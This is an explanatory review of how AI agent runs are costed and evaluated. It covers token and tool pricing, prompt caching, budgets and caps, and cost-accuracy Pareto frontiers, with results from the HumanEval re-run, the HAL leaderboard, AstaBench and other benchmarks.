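# Cost-aware evaluation of AI agents and agents that track their own budgets

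## What an agent run costs and what a budget is

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action and seeing the result until it stops or outside code stops it. Every pass through the loop costs money, and two agents that solve the same share of a benchmark's tasks can spend very different amounts. Cost-aware evaluation means reporting that spending alongside accuracy. Related research examines whether an agent works better when it can see how much of its budget remains. Both depend on how the cost of a run is calculated.

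### The loop and the scaffold

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop used by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which is typical. A program builds a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is one use of an outside function such as a shell command or a web search. The program runs any tool call, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user and requests no more tools, which can be after hundreds of tool calls. Anthropic documents the same loop for its coding agent, Claude Code.

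The scaffold is the prompts, tools and control code around the model (Bolin calls it the "harness"). In the ReAct loop, a common design, the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task.

The scaffold determines how much text goes into each prompt and which tools the agent has, so it affects both the cost of a run and the answers. In *TraceBench*, Bendinelli, Dox and Holz (2026) test whether agents can work out which property of a simulated mechanical system changed. They treat the model, scaffold and settings together as the agent. They ran each of four models in a different scaffold and caution that the scaffolds may account for part of any difference in the results.

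### How providers bill for a run

Providers charge for models by the token, a chunk of text that is often a word or part of one. Input tokens are everything the model reads in a request. Output tokens are everything it writes, including its reasoning and tool calls, and they cost more. In OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list of November 2026, a million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra cost $8 and a million output tokens cost $40. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20 for the same amounts.

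The provider charges less for text it has processed recently, through a feature called prompt caching. It stores the intermediate results of its computation on a prompt and reuses them when a later prompt begins with exactly the same tokens. The match ends at the first difference, so changing one character near the top loses the discount on everything below it, as Zhang, Guo and colleagues explain in *Silent and Costly* (2026). Anthropic charges a tenth of the input price for cached text on most of its models, a twentieth on Opus 5.5 and a fortieth on Claude Fable 5.2. Storing the text costs 1.25 times the input price to keep it available for five minutes, and twice the input price for an hour.

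Some tools carry their own fee. OpenAI and Anthropic both charge $10 per 1,000 web searches, and OpenAI charges $2.50 per 1,000 searches of a customer's stored files. Anthropic charges no fee for fetching a web page, but the customer pays for the tokens on the page, which can cost far more than the search that found it. Anthropic estimates that a research paper PDF has about 125,000 tokens, which would cost $0.50 at the Opus 5.5 input price, as much as fifty searches.

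Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, a study of web-search agents, combine the two kinds of charge in one formula:

**cost of a run = token cost + Σ (calls to tool *i* × price per call of tool *i*)**

The sum runs over all the tools the agent has. The two cost terms tend to rise together, because each tool call returns text that the model has to read. Some bills need a third term for rented computing time. In Anthropic's worked example, a one-hour hosted session with Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input tokens ($0.20) and 15,000 output tokens ($0.30), and the hour of computing time adds $0.08.

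### Why long runs become expensive

In an agent loop, each request carries the full history of the run so far. Suppose every turn adds 2,000 tokens to that history. The first request holds 2,000 tokens, the second 4,000 and the twentieth 40,000. Over 20 turns the model reads 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420,000 input tokens, although the history never grows beyond 40,000.

The run costs $2.10 at $5 per million input tokens, the price Bendinelli and colleagues used for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. If the provider bills repeated text at a tenth of that price, the 40,000 new tokens cost $0.20 and the 380,000 repeated ones cost $0.19, for a total of about $0.39. These figures exclude output tokens and the fee for writing to the cache.

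| Turns (illustration) | Input tokens read | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.55 | $0.15 |
| 20 | 420,000 | $2.10 | $0.39 |
| 40 | 1,640,000 | $8.20 | $1.18 |

Without caching, going from 20 turns to 40 roughly quadruples the bill, because the total grows with the square of the number of turns. Bolin's statement that cache hits make the cost of running the model linear instead of quadratic refers to the provider's computation. The customer still pays a little for every cached token on every turn, so the cached bill in the table triples when the run doubles in length.

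Real runs are often longer than 20 turns. Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) say in *Don't Break the Cache* that research and coding agents make 30 to 50 or more tool calls in a session. They ran an agent on a benchmark of research questions with and without caching, using 40 sessions per condition, and found that caching cut the cost by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. Most of the saving seems to have come from caching a 10,000-token block of instructions at the top of every prompt, so an agent with short instructions may well save less.

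A bug can also make an agent lose the discount without anyone noticing. Zhang and colleagues studied 120 caching faults that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. Of these, 108 had caused no error, and typically the agent still worked but the run cost more and took longer. In PrivateGPT, a program for asking questions about one's own documents, a developer had put the current time, down to fractions of a second, at the start of the instructions, so no prompt matched the one before. In another agent, code that reassembled the instructions on every turn raised costs by about 75%. An agent's dollar cost therefore partly reflects how carefully its developers wrote the scaffold.

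Each model's context window, the largest number of tokens it can handle in one request, limits how long the history can grow. When the history passes a set threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues from there. Later requests are smaller, but the shortened history is new text, so the provider charges full price for it once before caching lowers the price again.

### Budgets, caps and disclosure

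A budget is the amount of money, tokens or tool calls that someone allows for a run before it starts. The realised cost is what the run actually consumes. Liu and colleagues express the relation as a constraint: for each tool *i*, the number of calls *cᵢ* must not exceed the budget *bᵢ*. Nothing in this constraint pushes spending up to the limit, and the gap can be large. They gave a ReAct agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro a search engine and a page reader, and set it hard web-search questions at three budget levels:

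| Budget (calls per tool) | Searches made, on average | Realised cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.87 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | 13.77 | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | 14.24 | 9.9 cents |

The last step more than tripled the budget but added about half a search. Anyone comparing agents by their budgets would think this one made seven times as many searches as it did.

Whoever sets a budget must also decide whether to enforce it and whether to tell the agent about it, and can do either without the other. An enforced cap is a limit in code outside the model that ends the run or blocks the next action, regardless of what the model outputs. Disclosure means telling the agent its budget, either once at the start or again at every step.

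In *Budgets*, an Anthropic tutorial, Avilla (2026) caps an agent's spending at $0.10 without mentioning the limit in the agent's instructions or the user's request. The agent writes market reports and is instructed to keep researching until it is confident that the report is complete. After 11 tool calls, ten of them web searches, the platform paused the run at $0.12. The run exceeded the cap because the platform checks spending between requests to the model, so the request that crosses the limit still finishes. Avilla then raised the cap to $5, and the agent resumed where it had stopped and finished at $1.83. The cap covers only the cost of tokens. At a cent each, the ten searches before the pause would have added $0.10, as much as the original cap.

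Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that gives the model a running countdown of the tokens it has left so that it can pace itself. The budget is advisory, and the model may exceed it when stopping halfway would be more disruptive than finishing. A separate setting places a hard limit on output, but that limit applies to each request, not to the run as a whole.

This countdown subtracts each token once, when the model writes it or first reads it, but the bill includes the history every time the scaffold resends it. An agent can therefore stay well within its token budget and still be expensive. The 20-turn run in the illustration would use roughly 40,000 tokens of such a budget, but the bill would cover 420,000 input tokens.

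Telling an agent how much of its budget remains can raise the cost of the run. The amount changes every turn, and if a developer's code updates it near the top of the prompt, the prompt no longer matches the cache. Anthropic advises developers to set the budget once and let its servers handle the countdown. Liu and colleagues instead add the remaining amount after each tool result, which leaves the earlier text unchanged.

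Deployed systems may both cap an agent's budget and tell the agent about the cap, so the effect of one can be mistaken for the effect of the other. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026), an experiment on coding agents, separates the two effects by comparing runs where the agent is told about the cap with runs where it is not. The phrase "budget awareness" can mean either that an agent adapts to its remaining budget or that it can judge how much more a task will need, and an agent might do one but not the other.

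### Comparing agents on cost and accuracy together

With two numbers for each agent, there is often no single ranking. Take four invented agents:

| Agent (invented) | Tasks solved | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | $0.10 |
| B | 50% | $0.60 |
| C | 60% | $0.50 |
| D | 70% | $2.00 |

C beats B outright because it solves more tasks and costs less. Real agents can differ in this way too. In tests by Bendinelli and colleagues, GPT-5.5 was more accurate than Claude Opus 4.6 in every condition and cost an average of $1.3 to $1.8 per run, compared with $5.2 to $8.6 for Opus.

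None of A, C and D beats the others on both cost and accuracy, because each gain in accuracy costs more money. These three make up the Pareto frontier, the set of agents that no other agent, or random mixture of agents, beats on both measures.

A fifth agent, E, solves 62% of tasks at $1.25 and is off the frontier only because of the clause about mixtures. No single agent beats E, which is more accurate than C and cheaper than D. But a user could flip a coin to assign each task to C or D, and over many tasks this would average 65% accuracy at $1.25, three points better than E for the same money. On a graph of accuracy against cost, the frontier is the line from A to C to D, and a user can reach any point between two neighbouring agents by changing the odds of the coin.

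But the coin flip keeps to a budget only on average. If every run costs about as much as its agent's average, an enforced cap of $1.50 per run rules out D, and therefore the mixture, so E becomes the most accurate agent that fits.

The best agent on the frontier depends on how much a solved task is worth. Moving from A to C costs $0.40 more per task and solves 20 more tasks per hundred, so each extra success costs $2. Moving from C to D costs $15 per extra success. Someone who values a solved task at $5 should choose C, even though D has higher accuracy.

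The first question is how to compare agents fairly when they differ in cost as well as accuracy, including what to count as cost. The second is how knowing its budget affects an agent, and in particular whether the agent does better work or only less work.

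## Why accuracy alone misleads: re-running published agents with their costs

An agent's benchmark score can rise simply because it gets more attempts. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) therefore argues that accuracy alone cannot show whether agent design is improving. The Princeton University group re-ran three published coding agents, recorded what they cost, and compared the agents with strategies that do little more than ask the model again.

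### How retrying raises a score

Suppose one attempt at a task succeeds with probability *p*, the attempts are independent, and the agent can check whether an attempt worked, for example by running tests on the code it wrote. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so:

**chance of success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k***

With *p* = 0.3 and *k* = 5, the success rate is 83%. The agent stops at its first success, so it makes about 2.8 attempts on average. A developer can therefore raise the success rate from 30% to 83% for less than three times the cost by adding a retry loop, without improving the agent's design.

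Cost per success, the total spending divided by the number of tasks solved, stays at 3.3 attempts per solved task whether the agent tries once or up to five times. In a review of capability metrics, the evaluation group METR (2026) calls this quantity "cost-of-pass" and defines it as the cost of one attempt divided by its probability of success.

Real benchmarks mix easy and hard tasks, so retrying makes each success more expensive. Suppose an agent solves half the tasks with probability 0.6 per attempt and can never solve the other half. It scores 30% with a single attempt per task. Allowing up to five attempts raises its score to just under 50%, but doubles the average number of attempts per success from 3.3 to 6.7, because most attempts go to tasks the agent cannot solve.

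Accuracy can keep rising even after a very large number of retries. AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 system for programming contests, solved close to 0% of problems on the first try, over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. If a leaderboard ranks agents only by accuracy, developers can therefore move up it by paying for more attempts.

### The HumanEval re-run

Kapoor and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Each problem comes with a few example tests that an agent may use, and separate tests decide whether the final answer is correct. In April 2024 they took three agents with public code and high reported scores. All three run the model's code on the example tests but respond differently when it fails. LDB has a model debug the program for up to ten rounds. Reflexion has the model write down why its solution failed before trying again. LATS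 searches through a tree of alternative solutions.

The three baselines have no such machinery:

- Retry sends GPT-4 the same prompt up to five times and stops when the code passes the example tests. It keeps the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, at zero. The model's output still varies a little from one call to the next.
- Warming does the same but raises the temperature from 0 on the first attempt to 0.3 on the next two and 0.5 on the last two, so that later attempts differ more from the first.
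- Escalation starts with a cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moves up to GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and finally GPT-4, but only when the code fails an example test.

They ran every agent five times on the whole benchmark. When two names appear in brackets after LDB, the first wrote the code and the second debugged it.

| Agent | Mean accuracy (lowest to highest run) | Mean cost of all 164 tasks |
|---|---|---|
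| GPT-3.5 alone | 73.9% (72.0–76.2) | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% (84.1–85.4) | $0.27 |
| LDB (GPT-3.5) | 80.2% (78.7–82.9) | $0.63 |
| GPT-4 alone | 89.6% (87.8–90.9) | $1.93 |
| LDB (GPT-4, GPT-3.5) | 91.0% (89.0–92.1) | $2.19 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% (92.1–93.9) | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% (91.4–92.7) | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% (86.0–90.9) | $3.90 |
| LDB (Reflexion, GPT-3.5) | 88.9% (86.6–91.5) | $4.19 |
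| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% (92.1–94.5) | $6.36 |
| LDB (Reflexion, GPT-4) | 92.9% (91.5–95.1) | $7.26 |
| LATS (GPT-3.5) | 80.4% (78.7–83.5) | $9.49 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% (82.3–91.5) | $134.50 |

LATS with GPT-4 cost about 55 times as much as warming (82 cents per problem compared with 1.5 cents), and its best run was less accurate than warming's worst. The most accurate version of LDB was as accurate as warming but cost 2.6 times as much. Another version of LDB, which used GPT-4 to write code and GPT-3.5 to debug it, was slightly cheaper than warming but about two percentage points less accurate.

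GPT-4 alone is off the Pareto frontier, even though no single agent in the table is both cheaper and more accurate, because a mix of two agents is more accurate at the same cost. Sending about three-quarters of the problems to warming and the rest to escalation would also cost $1.93, but would solve about 91% of all the problems, compared with 89.6% for GPT-4 alone.

The retry formula greatly overstates what the baselines gained. If attempts were independent, an agent with 89.6% accuracy would almost never fail five times in a row, yet retrying reached only 92%. The model tends to fail repeatedly on the same problems, and the example tests let some wrong programs through. Escalation scored below GPT-4 alone because a cheap model's program sometimes passed the example tests and then failed the final ones. Retrying works only as well as the check used to decide when to stop, and many tasks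 outside programming have no automatic check. Without one, common ways of choosing among answers stop improving after several hundred samples, according to work by Brown and colleagues that METR quotes.

HumanEval has long been public, so newer models might have seen its problems in training. Kapoor and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and got similar results. LATS with GPT-4 scored 83.5% for $360, while warming scored 90.6% for $3.88. Escalation did better this time, scoring 87.6% against 86.5% for GPT-4 alone, at a seventh of the cost.

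None of the papers introducing the three agents had compared them with retry, warming or escalation, or reported cost as a main result. Yet many researchers had credited planning, reflection and debugging with agents' high scores on HumanEval. Some of the published accuracies were also too high. Many exceeded the best of the five re-runs, and the code for LATS had marked some failed tasks as correct. High costs make such errors harder to catch, because few people can afford to repeat an evaluation. The coding agent SWE-agent has a spending cap of $4 per task, so one run on the more than 2,000 tasks of SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues, could cost over $8,000.

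The scores are out of date, since far stronger models have replaced GPT-4, and newer leaderboards, such as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, routinely record cost. GPT-4 alone also solved nearly 90% of the benchmark, which left complex designs little room to do better. The re-run is good evidence that these particular designs were not worth their cost on short programming problems, but weak evidence about harder work.

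### Optimising cost and accuracy together

Developers who measure cost can also try to reduce it. Kapoor and colleagues demonstrated this on HotPotQA, a benchmark whose questions each require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Their agent writes a search query, reads the passages it finds, writes another query and then answers. They counted a question as solved if the agent had retrieved all the documents needed to answer it.

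They built the agent with DSPy, a framework that improves prompts automatically by adding worked examples from successful runs. The examples raise accuracy, but they make every prompt longer, and the user pays for them on every question. DSPy included up to eight examples without regard to cost. The group's own version looked for settings that gave high accuracy with few tokens. It searched over:

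- the temperature of each step in the agent
- the number of worked examples, up to eight
- which examples to include
- whether to add formatting instructions

The search used 100 training questions, half to collect possible examples and half to score 16 candidate designs. Of the designs with the best trade-offs, the most accurate was then tested on 200 new questions.

| Model and design | Accuracy | Variable cost per 100 questions | One-off cost of optimising |
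|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, unoptimised | 43.6% | $0.095 | none |
| GPT-3.5, DSPy few-shot | 47.0% | $0.384 | $0.03 |
| GPT-3.5, DSPy random search | 49.5% | $0.376 | $2.70 |
| GPT-3.5, joint optimisation | 50.9% | $0.174 | $2.71 |
| Llama-3 70B, unoptimised | 44.8% | $0.194 | none |
| Llama-3 70B, DSPy few-shot | 62.2% | $0.661 | $0.03 |
| Llama-3 70B, DSPy random search | 61.7% | $0.643 | $4.82 |
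| Llama-3 70B, joint optimisation | 60.1% | $0.374 | $3.84 |

Joint optimisation cut the variable cost by 53% for GPT-3.5 and 41% for Llama-3 70B compared with DSPy's own optimisers. Accuracy stayed about the same, and the small drop for Llama was within the variation between runs.

With GPT-3.5, the search cost about $2.69 more up front than the few-shot method but saved about a fifth of a cent per question, so it broke even after 1,275 questions. With Llama it broke even after 1,332, and the group gives roughly 1,350 tasks as the rule for both models. A product with thousands of users would reach that number quickly, but a one-off project might not. Compared with DSPy's random search, which also needs expensive optimisation, the savings begin almost immediately.

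The size of the cuts depends partly on how wasteful the starting point was, since an agent with short prompts would have less to trim. The error bars cover only repeated runs of the finished designs. They don't account for the fact that another search might have found a better or worse design.

### Evaluating a model and choosing a product

Whether an evaluation should include dollar costs depends on its purpose. Researchers who evaluate a model want to know which changes to its training data or architecture improved it. Kapoor and colleagues accept that dollar costs make this harder to see, because prices fall over time and a large company may charge less because of its scale rather than its science. For such comparisons, they consider it reasonable to hold training computation constant instead.

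A company choosing a model or agent for a product has an engineering question, and what matters is what it will actually pay. If prices fell last month, the evaluation should use the new prices.

Kapoor and colleagues object to substitutes for price in this second setting. Their example is a chart that Mistral published in 2024 to promote its model Mixtral 8x22B. The chart compared models by active parameters, the parameters a network uses to process any one token. By this measure, an earlier model, Mixtral 8x7B, looked about as expensive as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 the provider Anyscale charged twice as much for Mixtral 8x7B as for Llama 2 13B. Customers who buy access to a model have no use for its parameter count, and developers who choose their own proxy can pick one that makes their models look better.

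The way a benchmark presents its questions can also distort costs. NovelQA tests models on questions about whole novels by giving the model the novel once, followed by all the questions. The group compared this with a retrieval system, which finds a few relevant passages for each question. Both were about 68% accurate, and retrieval cost roughly half as much on the benchmark ($52.80 against $99.80). But readers ask questions one at a time, so the model would have to process the novel again for each one. The group estimates that retrieval would then be more than 20 times cheaper. Prompt caching would shrink that gap today if the questions came close together.

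Even researchers who don't care what agents cost to run need to control for spending when they compare agent designs. Otherwise they cannot tell whether an agent scored higher because its design is better or because it made more attempts.

### Prices that change and differ

One objection to reporting costs in dollars is that the figures go out of date. Providers charge different prices for the same model, can change them overnight and may give bulk discounts. Kapoor and colleagues propose publishing the number of input and output tokens alongside the dollar cost so that anyone can recalculate it at current prices, and they built a small web tool that does this. If an agent uses prompt caching, the recalculation also needs the number of cached tokens.

 

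Price changes matter less when two agents use the same model. If all GPT-4 prices fell by the same proportion, LATS would still cost about 55 times as much as warming. Price changes affect escalation more, because its advantage depends on the price gap between cheap and expensive models. The ratio for LATS also depends on the model version, and was 93 with the June 2023 models.

### Whether harder tasks reward complex designs

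Most HumanEval problems need only one call to a good model, but to repair a large program, an agent must find the right file, change it and test the result. Kapoor and colleagues allowed that debugging and reflection might help on such tasks. In the journal version, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) added a counterexample to their scepticism. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, outperformed GPT-4o with retries and reflection, even after accounting for the computation used.

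Scaffolds have made a large difference on software tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%, depending on the scaffold. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is only 73.2% to 77.6%, and a minimal scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, reaches 76.8%. The comparison mixes two Opus versions, but it suggests that elaborate scaffolds matter less as models improve. The survey attributes the remaining differences partly to extra computation, so better design may explain only part of them.

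*ReCreate* (2026) compares five open-source agents that all use GPT-4o on 300 software issues. Only 52 issues were solved by all five, and even the best agent missed 37 that at least one other agent solved. Different designs may suit different problems, but part of the effect could come from retrying alone, since five runs of a single agent would also solve somewhat different sets of issues.

*When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (Dong and Shigida, 2026) directly tested retrying on 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. It compared three ways to use up to $2 or 50 model calls per problem: repeatedly asking the model for complete solutions, one long SWE-agent run, and three shorter SWE-agent runs. Repeated asking solved more problems at every budget, for every model and difficulty level. However, the contest's judge checked each sampled solution, while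 an agent run seems to have received a verdict only on its final answer. This favours repeated asking, and a user without such a judge would gain less from it.

They also derive a rule for choosing between methods. If an attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, a budget *C* pays for *C*/*c* attempts, and all of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^(*C*/*c*). The best method for a large budget is therefore the one with the highest value of:

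**−ln(1 − *p*) / *c***

Suppose a single call costs 2 cents and succeeds 10% of the time, while an agent run costs 50 cents and succeeds 60% of the time. Dividing −ln(1 − success rate) by the cost in dollars gives the call a score of 5.3 and the agent 1.8. If attempts are independent, spending one dollar on 50 calls gives a 99.5% chance of at least one success, compared with 84% for two agent runs.

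The rule also shows when a complex agent is worth its price. If a single call has no chance of solving a task, its score is zero and retries won't help, so an agent with any chance of solving it is better. Dong and Shigida expect agents to keep their advantage in software engineering, where they have to navigate files and run tests.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) also finds that, across several domains, simple baselines are competitive with elaborate systems that repeatedly modify programs and keep the best ones.

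A higher-scoring agent may cost more without the extra spending having caused its higher score. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), scaffolds for OpenAI's Codex that scored higher on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark with successive levels, also used more tokens. Extra reasoning may have raised the scores, but an agent that reaches more levels also has more work to spend tokens on. Separating these explanations requires running each scaffold at several budgets.

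### Measuring the most a model can do

Safety evaluators have a reason to set high token limits, because a model capable of carrying out a cyberattack may fail under a low one. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made this case in March 2026 with the security company Irregular. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* says decision-makers need "accurate capability ceiling estimates, not point estimates at fixed budgets". About 8% of the institute's tasks were solved only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens per attempt.

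The choice of budget can considerably change an evaluation's conclusion. In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimated the longest cyber tasks, measured in human working time, that models complete 80% of the time. For the leading models, the estimate rose from about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. Even very large limits may be too low. When AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per run on simulated networks, the model's performance was still improving at the limit.

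Larger token budgets help more in some settings than in others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Gain from more tokens (points) | Gain from resubmitting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
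| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two gains overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems and varies widely (11.7 ± 11.0 points). Resubmission helped on all five benchmarks, but the scoring credited each run with its best answer, even when the model could not identify which answer that was. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks. As with HumanEval, some of the gain depends on having a reliable way to check answers.

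Evaluators can set a generous spending limit and still report cost if they publish the whole curve of performance against spending. A single score at a very high limit leaves out what the performance costs. The philosopher Toby Ord notes that running a model far past the point where it stops improving is fine for finding its ceiling, but the total spending then doesn't show how much it took to get there. METR considers a raw score sufficient when extra spending barely changes the result, and otherwise recommends measures that account for spending.

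AISI and Irregular used the curve to find the budget with the lowest cost per success, where an attacker would get the most for their money. On difficult tasks, cost per success was high at small budgets because few attempts succeeded. It fell at larger budgets, then rose again as runs continued after the model had already gone wrong. At the 50-million-token limit, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60.

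Cost also affects who could misuse a capability. McFadyen and colleagues point out that results at high budgets show what well-funded groups could do, while results at low budgets show what everyone else could do. For the same reason, Kapoor and colleagues recommend that safety benchmarks include cost. As prices fall, many more people may be able to afford an attack that only a well-funded group can afford today.

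## What leaderboards that record cost have found

The HumanEval re-run covered three agent designs on short programming problems. Several leaderboards now record cost for many more agents, on tasks that can take hours. In 2025, more expensive agents were rarely better. The results for 2026 are mixed, and on two recent leaderboards the most expensive agent is also the best.

### How HAL records cost

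The Princeton group behind the HumanEval re-run also built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks, which cover web browsing, programming, scientific research and airline customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, a little under $2 each. The group ran some models at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

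To enter an agent in HAL, a developer wraps it in a function that takes a task and returns an answer. HAL's software runs each task in its own container or virtual machine and logs every model call, labeled by task, with the tokens it used. It then adds up each task's tokens and multiplies them by the providers' prices as of 24 September 2025. This makes costs comparable across agents without relying on developers' own figures. HAL is known to overstate costs for the SWE-Agent scaffold, however, because it charged full price for tokens even though the scaffold uses prompt caching.

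### Which agents reached HAL's frontier

The most expensive run was on the Pareto frontier of cost and accuracy in only one of the nine benchmarks, where it was also the most accurate. In the other eight, a cheaper run was at least as accurate.

On average, less than a third of the models were on the frontier for a given benchmark. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on it most often, for seven of the nine benchmarks, followed by GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort, with four each. Claude Opus 4.1's input tokens cost twelve times as much as GPT-5's, and it reached the frontier on one benchmark out of eight. It did better when the group counted tokens instead of dollars. The group left it out of the ninth benchmark, Online Mind2Web, because they expected the runs to cost about $20,000.

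More reasoning did not reliably help either. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort 36 times, keeping the model, scaffold and benchmark the same. Accuracy was equal or lower with higher effort in 21 of the comparisons. The abstract's claim that reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs is too strong. If effort made no difference, accuracy would still be lower in about half of the comparisons by chance, and ties would add to the count. The "high" setting for the Anthropic models was also modest, at 4,096 reasoning tokens.

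Newer models have a much wider range. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, ran Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort levels. From the lowest level to the highest, output rose elevenfold and the model's score on the company's Intelligence Index rose from 58 to 66. Going from the second-highest level to the highest added one point and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, extra reasoning helped on the harder of two benchmarks but was unnecessary on the easier one.

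HAL's most striking price gap is on Online Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites. GPT-5 with the SeeAct scaffold scored 42.3% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with the Browser-Use scaffold scored 40.0% for $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues use this pair to show how much scaffolds matter, but the agents also use different models at different prices, so it is unclear from this pair how much of the gap comes from the scaffold.

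Their comparison of specialised and general scaffolds is easier to interpret because it keeps the model fixed. On two benchmarks, one about reproducing research papers and one about software issues, the specialised scaffold was more accurate in 20 of 24 comparisons, but the general scaffold was usually cheaper.

Most of these results come from a single run per agent, because repeated runs would have cost too much. HAL's software benchmark has only 50 tasks, so the standard error for an agent that solves half of them is about seven percentage points. Luck in a single run could therefore put an agent on the frontier or keep it off. The overall pattern is more trustworthy than any single agent's place because it holds across nine benchmarks.

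### HAL's later results

Princeton University's *HAL* website now lists 26,597 runs. The group has paused adding new models in order to study reliability, so the site does not cover the models of late 2026. It does include several agents that came out after the original paper's models, and some of them are both cheaper and more accurate than Opus 4.1:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.1 | Later agent |
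|---|---|---|
| GAIA (web research) | 68.5%, $562 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 74.5%, $178 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini (software) | 68.0%, $1,351 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, high effort: 72.0%, $464 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (reproducing papers) | 51.1%, $412 | Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code: 77.8%, $87 |

The CORE-Bench result also shows that changing the scaffold can change both the score and the cost of the same model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% for $169 in the benchmark's own scaffold, Princeton University's *CORE Agent*, and 77.8% for about half the cost in Claude Code. After the group corrected grading errors by hand, the score rose to 95.5%, and they declared the benchmark solved.

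The price gap is even larger on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. OpenAI's o3 in a scaffold with tools scored 9.2% for $111, and o4-mini in a simpler scaffold scored the same for $1.74. This suggests that the tools were not yet worth their cost. The tie is only weak evidence that the two agents are equally able, because both failed more than nine tasks in ten.

### Cheap tokens and expensive runs

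An agent that uses a model with a lower price per token can still cost more to run. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) tested 57 agents on more than 2,400 scientific research problems, such as finding papers, analysing data and running experiments. Gemini Flash and Llama Scout cost between 3 and 25 times less per token than o3 or Claude Sonnet, but a ReAct agent built on the cheaper models could cost twice as much to run because they took more steps or got stuck in loops. The agent was also less accurate with the cheaper models.

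Bragg and colleagues take more care over cost than most. They calculate every agent's cost from one frozen list of prices, including the discount for cached text, and recalculate all the old results when they update the list. They also offer standard search tools that return the same papers to every agent, so agents that use these tools can't win by having access to better sources.

The best agent in Bragg and colleagues' evaluation, Asta v0, combines several specialised agents and scored 53%. A plain ReAct loop scored 44% with GPT-5 and 32% with GPT-5 mini. The GPT-5 mini version cost 4 cents per problem, less than a tenth of what the best agents cost. The cost of Asta v0 excludes the engineering effort of building it, which they describe as significantly higher than for a general agent.

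### Three-hour tasks

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 long command-line tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program or working out how unknown scientific software behaves. Each run could last up to three hours. The benchmark scored partial progress from 0 to 1 and counted a task as solved at 0.95 or above.

The average cost was $48.41 per task, but one model accounts for more than half of that figure. GPT-6 Astra cost $397 per task, and the other 14 models averaged $23.50. Six of the models show the range:

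| Model | Tasks solved (of 77) | Cost of all 77 tasks | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan hy4 | 15 | $285 | $19 |
| GLM-5.3 | 12 | $1,450 | $121 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | $2,471 | $145 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15 | $2,873 | $192 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | $5,205 | $163 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 37 | $30,581 | $838 |

Here the strongest model is also the most expensive, so a buyer has to decide how much the extra successes are worth. Each additional solved task costs about $290 when moving from hy4 to Sol and about $5,100 when moving from Sol to Astra. Kimi K3 is on the frontier that Li and colleagues draw, but it falls off if tasks can be split between models. Sending 44% of the tasks to Sol and the rest to hy4 would cost the same as Kimi K3 and solve about 22 or 23 tasks instead of 17.

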